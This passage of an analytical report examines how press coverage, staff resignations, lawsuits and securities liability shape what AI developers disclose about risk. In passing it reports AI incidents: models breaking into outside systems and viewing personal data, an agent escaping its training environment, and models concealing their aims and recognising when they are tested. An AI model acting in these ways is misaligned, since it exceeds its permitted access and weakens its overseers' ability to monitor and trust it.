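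A study that matches news stories to disclosures by date can credit the press with disclosures it did not cause, even when the two are only hours apart. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's departure as head of its work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework shortly afterwards, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI could not have rewritten the framework in an afternoon, and a spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it. The reporter's question could at most have affected the hour of publication.

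### How often pressure meets denial

These cases are a poor guide to how companies usually respond, because people remember the ones where something happened. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) looks more systematically at how organisations responded in 43 disputes where people affected by AI, campaigners, staff or regulators made demands of them. Many of the organisations used more than one tactic.

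| Response | Cases (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Defending the system as the right choice | 20 |
| Avoiding scrutiny, for example by claiming a trade secret | 16 |
| Denying responsibility | 15 |
| Denying or playing down the harm | 15 |
| Restricting who could bring a challenge, or where | 9 |
| Making a partial concession or delaying | 5 |
| Giving no substantive response | 2 |

The organisation denied responsibility or harm in 26 of the 43 cases (60%). In three more, it delayed or conceded only in part, bringing the total to 29 (67%). Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An executive of an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about the charity's chatbot, and acknowledged the problem only after evidence and public pressure built up.

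Of the 26 cases that involved denial, 20 still led to some withdrawal, repair or wider reform. Organisations backed down fastest when the harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible, and they had an easy alternative. The British government, for example, abandoned its exam-grading algorithm in August 2020, within days of the protests, because it could use teachers' grades instead.

These proportions do not apply directly to frontier developers. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases and drew many from earlier research on organisations that had abandoned an algorithm, so successful challenges are probably over-represented. Only about a fifth of the disputes involved frontier developers, and several of those concerned copyright or personal data.

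The two campaigns most closely related to safety frameworks achieved the least. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no pause followed. In 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike to demand that Anthropic stop its race towards human-level AI, and news reports recorded no dialogue with the company. Pi and colleagues point out that such campaigns concern harms that have not yet happened and make demands that threaten developers' core business.

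Pressure from a company's own staff has a better but still mixed record. In March 2018, reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. By June, Google had said it would let the contract expire in 2019, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. But when staff protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, Google kept the contract. Project Nimbus bars the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott, which shows that a company expecting pressure can bind itself in advance not to give way.

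### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The largest surge of attention so far came from one employee. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed about that belief and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger added that the risk from present models was low.

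Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he gave interviews to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no stake in its valuation.

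Four days later, on 12 September, the companies' leaders changed their public position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing that developers should slow down when safeguards could not keep pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

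The sequence looks like a typical effect of attention. Coxon had revealed no accident or test result, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. If his posts influenced the executives, they did so by changing what the public and other staff thought, since they added no new evidence of danger.

But that evidence had been accumulating for months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis had proposed a standards body that month that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had resigned shortly before Coxon, complaining of underinvestment in safety. Altman said the pace of development had already been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI.

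Amodei said he was responding to measured risk. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also said he had seen little sense in proposals to slow down in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. A chief executive has an obvious interest in presenting a decision as a response to evidence, but the contrast with 2023 gives his account some support. The pause letter that year also attracted enormous attention and asked for something similar, yet the developers did not agree to it, so attention alone was evidently not enough then.

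The incidents and the faster progress probably made the executives willing to support a slowdown, while Coxon's resignation probably affected when they said so and perhaps how strongly. Staff opinion may have mattered as much as the public's. By early October, 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that the signers were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

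In September, the companies offered mostly words. Any of them could have slowed down immediately, but their executives' proposals depended on rivals and governments doing the same. Competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition were obstacles, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

One promise was more specific. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders can check whether such evaluators exist and ask them what they have seen, so this promise would be harder to satisfy only on paper than a promise to be careful. On 9 October, OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

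Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. The company may have given up little by ruling out that year, since its finance chief had told staff the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk's support also had a commercial side, because Anthropic rents a large amount of data-centre capacity from him.

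When developers speak plainly about danger, their words can later be used against them. In November, campaigners sued five developers to block further work on their models and quoted the executives' past warnings, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). A company's lawyers might well conclude that its leaders should say less about danger.

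### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reporters learn much of what they know about developers from staff, so how a company treats its staff affects how much later becomes public. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside evaluator. METR had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and published a detailed report in late August.

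The researchers gave their account on 8 October, in posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the firings told remaining staff they could be next if they raised concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

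OpenAI answered the next day. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. It generally keeps employment matters private, which is ordinary practice, but this means outsiders cannot check its most important claim.

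In both accounts, information passed from OpenAI's staff to an outside safety organisation. The accounts differ on whether the researchers were allowed to share it and on what else OpenAI found. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports the letter's claim that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The public evidence is consistent with either an honest dispute over confidentiality or a pretext for removing critics.

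OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its team for controlling future superintelligent systems, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In that case, too, it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Companies sometimes have good reason to dismiss people who share valuable secrets, and safety researchers are unusually at risk of this because their work involves talking to outsiders.

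Whoever is right, the dismissals could make staff more cautious. The researchers said they feared their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Not long before, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. If employees stop talking to evaluators and reporters, coverage will become less accurate, and in the game of developers and users, the press's power depends on its accuracy. If accuracy (q) fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the amount a developer would be willing to pay for safety would halve, even if the number of stories stayed the same.

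Publicity did lead OpenAI to make some concessions. In the same statement, it promised to embed outside assessors and announce the details within weeks. It also endorsed the researchers' call for an industry-wide commitment to keep models monitorable, but it did not reinstate the researchers.

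## Lawsuits and liability to investors

A court can order a company to hand over internal records and pay for harm. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company publish more, because it may be sued for failing to warn people of a danger it knew about. The threat can also make it publish less, because a published warning helps to prove that the company knew of the danger.

### Early warnings, and silence after a lawsuit

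Most research on this question concerns shareholders. When a listed US company misleads investors, those who bought shares at too high a price can sue together, and their combined losses grow the longer the company hides the truth. Suppose a concealed problem makes each share $10 too expensive and investors buy a million shares a day. The company would face claims of about $50 million if it admitted the problem after five days, and about $500 million if it waited 50 days.

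*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) tested whether managers act as if the risk of investor lawsuits matters, using earnings disclosures from 1981 to 1990 by a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies. Managers disclosed early about 25% of the quarterly results that badly disappointed investors, but fewer than 10% of other results. Managers who cared only about the current share price would have released good news early instead.

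Managers may warn investors about bad results because they fear lawsuits, or because investors avoid companies that surprise them. But about three-quarters of the time, managers gave no warning of even the worst results.

In a later study, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found some evidence that earlier disclosure led to smaller settlements. But companies also disclosed early more often in quarters that led to lawsuits, because very bad news prompts both early disclosure and lawsuits. Someone who looked only at that correlation could conclude that early disclosure attracts lawsuits.

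Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, compared companies' disclosures before and after 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005, all of which concerned what the company had told investors. They found that companies disclosed less after being sued, especially statements that investors could later hold against them, even though Congress had given forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. A company in trouble may have other reasons to disclose less, so the lawsuits may not explain all of the change.

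The two findings are compatible. The threat of a lawsuit may push companies to disclose bad news sooner if it will come out anyway, while being sued discourages them from making predictions that might turn out wrong.

Changes in the law are a better test because companies do not choose them, but studies of these changes also have conflicting results. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when legal changes reduced the threat of investor suits, and more when the threat increased. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies published more after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. The results may differ because the studies examined different types of lawsuit.

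These results apply only in part to AI developers. A listed company has to report its earnings every quarter, so a manager can delay bad news but not withhold it indefinitely. Most safety tests have no such reporting deadline. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none until November 2026, so investors' claims did not build up with each day's trading. Damages in an injury suit depend on the harm, so early disclosure reduces them only if it prevents some of that harm. A developer that fears injury claims therefore has a good reason to fix a dangerous product but a weaker reason to describe the danger publicly.

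### Two chatbot cases

OpenAI and Character.AI each changed their products after the family of a teenage user who died by suicide sued the company. Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Sewell Setzer, 14, died in February 2024 after a long attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters and is not a frontier developer.

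| | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 11 April 2025 | 28 February 2024 |
| When the company could have known | During the conversations, from late 2024 | During the conversations, from April 2023 |
| Lawsuit | 26 August 2025 | 22 October 2024 |
| First major press coverage | 26 August 2025 | 23 October 2024 |
| First response | 26 August 2025: promises parental controls | 22 October 2024: announces new safety features, including a pop-up with a suicide helpline |
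| Main measure | 29 September 2025: releases parental controls | 25 November 2025: ban on open-ended chat for under-18s takes effect |
| Days from harm to lawsuit | 137 | 237 |
| Days from lawsuit to main measure | 34 | 399 |

OpenAI had at least some information before Adam's death. The family's complaint alleges that the company's automatic filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. A flag does not mean that a member of staff read the conversation. OpenAI later denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. But if the allegation is right, evidence of danger accumulated for months without anyone intervening.

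Within hours of the family filing suit, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The New York Times also published a long account of the case that day. OpenAI must have already known about the problem, so the suit or the coverage explains the timing of the admission better than new evidence does.

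It is less clear that the suit caused the parental controls. On 4 August, three weeks before the suit, OpenAI announced break reminders and said it was developing tools to detect distress. Some of the work was therefore already under way, and the suit may mainly have brought the release forward.

Character.AI took much longer to adopt its more costly measure. Like OpenAI, it first responded with inexpensive features on the day of the suit. Over the following year more families sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Setzer case proceed, which made a large payout more likely. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions, and Character.AI announced its ban the next day.

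The bill alone cannot explain the ban, because no company decides overnight to turn away its younger users. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. A defendant has a reason not to name a lawsuit as a cause, since the plaintiffs could present that as an admission, but regulators and legislators had also become a more immediate threat by then. The case is better evidence that pressure from several sources leads to a costly measure than that a lawsuit alone does.

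### Why suits and press coverage are hard to separate

News outlets covered both lawsuits within a day. Lawyers often give reporters a complaint in advance because publicity strengthens their position. Reporters value complaints because they contain material that is hard to get elsewhere, such as a dead teenager's conversations. American law also gives reporters considerable protection when they accurately report what a court document alleges. The numbers of lawsuits and news stories will therefore tend to rise together.

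Pi and colleagues similarly found that several interacting factors shaped the outcomes of the 43 AI disputes they studied. Besides clear responsibility and an easy alternative, these included how visible the dispute was and whether anyone could enforce a decision. The importance of each factor shifted as a dispute went on. A suit that achieves little by itself might matter once a campaign has formed around it.

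To separate the effect of legal claims from the effect of publicity, researchers would need claims that nobody reported. Such claims exist, but outsiders rarely learn of them because companies settle some before anyone files a suit and send others to private arbitration. News coverage without a lawsuit is easier to find. Google improved its AI search answers after news coverage of one that recommended putting glue on pizza, so publicity can be enough when the fix is cheap. There is no equally clear example of a developer changing its product because of a lawsuit that attracted no publicity.

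Settlements also keep evidence from becoming public. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's. A trial might have made public internal records showing when staff learned of the danger, the date needed to compare lags. A company that expects to hand over its records may also write less down, or publish a damaging fact before its opponents can.

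### Warnings as evidence: the suits of 2026

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The claims include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and failure to warn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to the state court in Highlands County.

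On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The motion relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's leaders. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. The motion also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. Florida presented the leaders' calls for regulation as a request to "tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

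The same lawsuit therefore gives OpenAI reasons both to be candid about danger and to hold back. The failure-to-warn and misrepresentation claims favour candour, because OpenAI could be liable for staying silent about dangers or for giving false reassurance. But the motion uses that candour as grounds for stopping the company's work. Specific warnings to users about ChatGPT help OpenAI's defence, while its leaders' speculation about catastrophe does not.

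In response to the motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The motion cannot have caused the pause, because OpenAI had reported on 25 September, three days earlier, that training, evaluation and any use of tools by those models remained paused. The pause came after an agent escaped through a gap in its training environment and reached a public chatbot, and it was the company's second in less than three months.

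The pause is one of the better examples of a developer responding to measured risk, because it was costly and followed a specific failure. But it came less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when Florida's original suit was already pending, so OpenAI also knew that outsiders would judge its response.

At the end of September, the judge had not ruled on the motion. Even a victory for Florida might have limited effect, because the consumer-protection law that the motion relies on allows injunctions that apply "throughout the state", and OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

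The campaigners' suit to block new models, filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, also relies on executives' warnings. The plaintiffs, who include the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. According to CBS News, the statements they cite as evidence include Altman's in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and one from 2025 in which Amodei suggested a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes.

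Altman's remark was eleven years old, and silence now would not erase it. If a developer's leaders have given such warnings for years, repeating them gives its opponents little new evidence. The developer has more to lose from a specific new admission, such as that staff switched off a filter or ignored a test result. If lawsuits make developers more guarded, they may hold back more in incident reports than in essays about the future of humanity, although outsiders learn more from the reports.

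American evidence law also protects safety measures more than disclosures. In federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to a safeguard that the company added after an accident, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict-liability claims, in which the plaintiff does not have to prove negligence. These rules cover the safeguard itself but usually not a published analysis of what went wrong, so a cautious company could add a safeguard and say as little as possible about why.

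### Material risk

Securities law, by contrast, can make silence unlawful. Listed companies in the United States must disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so an unlikely disaster can qualify. A 1% chance of losing half of a company's value reduces its expected value by 0.5%, as much as a 50% chance of losing 1% does.

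However, the test concerns investors' money, so harm to other people counts only if it costs the company money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, a catastrophe that killed millions of people might count for little more under this test than an ordinary bankruptcy.

Companies list such risks under "risk factors" in their annual reports (10-K filings) and in the prospectus they issue when they first sell shares to the public. The list also protects the company, because under the 1995 law investors generally cannot sue over a forecast that turned out wrong if meaningful warnings accompanied it. This gives companies a reason to warn of every risk they can think of.

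Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, provide evidence that companies respond to the risk of lawsuits when deciding what to disclose. Before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, required companies to disclose risk factors in 2005, those at greater risk of a lawsuit disclosed more of them, updated them more and wrote them in plainer language. After 2005 the other companies caught up. Fear of lawsuits seems to have improved the warnings while they were voluntary, and the legal requirement then largely replaced that fear as the main reason for them.

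A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' data. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not tell investors, and stated in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer would run the same risk if it warned investors that its models might one day break into other people's systems when they already had.

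### How generic the warnings are

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues conducted the largest study of what companies tell investors about AI, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). They searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

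Many of these companies have little to do with AI. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some of them face real risks from other people's AI, such as automated fraud. But a warning takes almost no effort to add, and a company that omits one when its competitors include it may look careless in court.

The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from the reports of about 50 companies. The most common risks were legal and competitive, such as the cost of complying with new rules or of falling behind rivals. The wording was often vague or hypothetical. Meta, for instance, warned that AI involved significant risks and might not improve its products. The largest technology companies tended to blame potential harm on outsiders who might misuse their models, and rarely mentioned their own role in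 building those models.

The researchers based this judgement about vagueness on their own reading and did not measure boilerplate systematically, although it can be measured. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, counted details such as names, places and amounts of money in companies' risk factors, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more of them. Investors evidently learn more from warnings that are specific to one company.

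None of the sentences in the sample mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI models, although the sample included Alphabet and Meta. Both had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks on that subject, and did so at around the same time as these annual reports. The keyword search may have missed some passages, but the contrast suggests that the two companies told the public about dangers they did not consider financially important enough to report to shareholders. Legal liability for omissions did not make the annual reports more informative than the voluntary documents.

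The cause of the rise in warnings is harder to establish. Possible causes include the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies' growing use of AI, increased press coverage, and the SEC's repeated warnings to companies to describe AI accurately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but that researchers still dispute whether the disclosures became more useful.

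### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Liability for a prospectus is stricter than for most corporate statements, because investors can sue over a false or misleading one without showing that the company meant to deceive them. The 1995 legal protection for forecasts also does not cover a first public sale. Anthropic had described the dangers of AI many times before, but never in a document subject to these liability rules.

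The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They included a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Length is weak evidence of candour, though, because long lists of risks may have become normal for companies with new technology. Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400 words for the risk factors in its prospectus.

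Warnings about what "could" happen are also weak evidence, because a company can hardly be wrong about them. Statements of fact are more informative. The prospectus disclosed that four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at an individual's personal information. After the Alphabet case, Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to report these events as facts. But the company had already published an account of such break-ins in July, before a prospectus required it to, so liability was not the reason the subject first became public.

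Some of the warnings undercut Anthropic's reassurances. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that a draft warned that models may be aware of being tested, which significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a related passage from the published version, in which Anthropic wrote that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company's August risk report had rated the risk from misalignment as low, and these warnings are a reason to put less weight on that rating.

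The two documents need not contradict each other, because the legal incentives for each differ. A company may be sued if reassurance in its prospectus proves wrong, but rarely for an unnecessary warning. It is therefore likely to sound more worried in a prospectus than in a risk report, even if its beliefs have not changed.

The prospectus gave less detail about what Anthropic does to reduce the danger. Wang and Soni report that the draft called returns on safety spending uncertain and did not disclose how much the company spent. Earlier in September, Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed that safety took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company thus told the public more about its resources for safety when no securities law was involved, perhaps because the figure is too small to matter to its finances, even if it could embarrass a company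 known for safety.

Anthropic also described most harms by their effect on the company. It warned that developing its models faster than its safeguards could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash against all of them. Anthropic thus has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, which may help explain its support for industry-wide commitments.

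Some of the risk factors resemble the claims in the chatbot lawsuits. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic as saying that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood", and that minors may be especially susceptible to harmful content. Lawsuits against other companies had shown by then that such harm could be expensive, so a reasonable investor would want to know about it. Litigation against one developer can therefore lead another to disclose a risk.

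CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Since a developer can pay only what it has, the threat of liability should influence what it says and does about ordinary harms more than about the worst ones.

Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Mills called it unusually candid. But in the close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a writer who follows AI risk, complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and played down the danger. Both judgements are reasonable. The prospectus is candid compared with ordinary ones, which don't discuss human extinction, but its warning that AI "could pose" such a risk is much milder than Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance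 that AI destroys humanity.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a rough comparison because it sold shares to the public under the same law. Its prospectus has about 38 pages of risk factors, and Anthropic's has 93. SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so the difference in attention to AI is probably larger than the page counts suggest. Liability sets a minimum for what both companies must disclose, but it cannot explain why Anthropic went so far beyond SpaceX. A prospectus that left out dangers Anthropic's chief executive had described for years would have been easy to attack in court, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic may also have written more out of conviction, or as marketing, because it sells itself to businesses as the careful developer.

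The sale went ahead despite the warnings. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each and offered about 956 million of its own, worth roughly $79 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). Investors might have paid more for a company with fewer warnings, but Anthropic had already given them most of these.

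## Incidents and recorded harm

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about break-ins that its models had already committed. Listed companies rarely disclose past incidents like these. In the largest study of the subject, half of the harm was of a kind that the company responsible never mentioned in its filings. When a company did warn of the relevant kind of harm, it had nearly always done so before the harm happened. Harm by itself, apart from the lawsuits and news stories that sometimes follow, therefore seems to add little to what companies tell investors.

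### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with what the companies responsible told investors before and after. They collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, mostly through news reports, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies registered with the SEC. No company can name an incident before it happens, so the researchers compared kinds of harm:

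1. A language model gave each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities or false information.
2. The model gave the same labels to passages about AI in the companies' filings.
3. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that risk type when the harm began.
4. They then checked whether the company disclosed it in its next annual or quarterly report, or reported the incident itself in a separate filing.

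A human coder labelled samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages and largely agreed with the model. Most incidents in the full dataset involved no SEC-registered company, and others lacked a filing from before or after the harm. Excluding both groups left 1,901 incidents in four categories.

| Category | Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed after it? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
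| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned investors about harmful AI content before the incident and did so again afterward. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk and did not add it afterward, so the researchers counted the incident as missed.

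The label "covered" is generous. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, one coder found that 46 matched a passage about the same kind of AI system, five matched nothing, and 43 matched only a general sentence about the company's AI. Alphabet, for example, warns in its filings that its AI efforts may create risks related to "harmful content, inaccuracies", which would fit a great many incidents.

In 1,049 of the incidents, the company had not already disclosed the type of risk involved. It did so afterwards in only 99 of these (9%), which make up the "eventually disclosed" category. This category should be larger if harm led companies to disclose. Even 9% may overstate the effect of harm, because nearly two-thirds of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks to their filings anyway.

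Covered incidents also had little effect on what companies disclosed. After 45% of them, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and after another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) also traced AI incidents into securities filings and found specific disclosure after 1.3% of them.

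A company that has already warned about crashes may see no need to say more after a crash, so the unchanged passages are weak evidence of concealment. The 950 missed incidents are harder to excuse this way, although the law only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and some of the incidents were probably too small to qualify.

### Which harms reach investors

How much companies disclosed depended heavily on the kind of harm. They disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for 2% (four of 169) of the incidents involving what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

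The gap could be a coincidence. A company that warns about many risks will sometimes match an incident by luck, and companies that warn about more risks might also have more system failures. To check, the researchers kept each company's incidents and filings for a given year fixed, randomly shuffled the risk types among those incidents, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Suppose a company had two chatbot errors and two disinformation incidents in one year, and had warned only about errors. Its warnings would match both errors and neither disinformation incident. After shuffling, they would match half of each group on average. If the real gap in match rates between the two kinds of harm were only luck, it would look much like the gap after shuffling.

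| | Disclosed beforehand, in reality | Disclosed beforehand, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

Chance therefore cannot explain why companies leave out social harms. It could explain most of their record on system failures, where the real figure is only eight points above the shuffled one. The gap between the two kinds of harm also appears within individual companies. Before the harm began, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms, while Meta had done so for 61% and 4%. But the test uses only filings from before each incident, so it shows which harms companies anticipate, not whether an incident prompts them to disclose.

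The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. Using seven broad categories instead of 24 lowers the share of social system harms that companies missed from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to the news media. If any mention of harm from AI counts as a match, companies missed 33% of social system harms and 20% of system failures. The narrow categories are more informative, but the claim that companies never warn about social harm holds only under a strict definition of a warning.

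### The rise after ChatGPT

Companies disclose far more AI risks than they used to. At the end of 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 13% of the companies in the study disclosed any harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Most risk types spread across companies at about the same time, rather than through gradual copying of the first companies to disclose them. Microsoft disclosed five risk types in August 2018, including discrimination and false information, but more than four years later no more than 5% of companies disclosed any of the five. Companies began disclosing a risk type on 972 occasions, and 27% of these fell in the first three months of 2024, when annual reports first covered a full year after ChatGPT's release. Social system harms were an exception, and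 the share of companies disclosing them has never exceeded 2%.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that a shared shock explains the rise better than companies' own incidents do. But as in other studies of the period after ChatGPT's release, the data cannot separate the effects of growing danger, growing attention, and the new rules that took effect in Europe.

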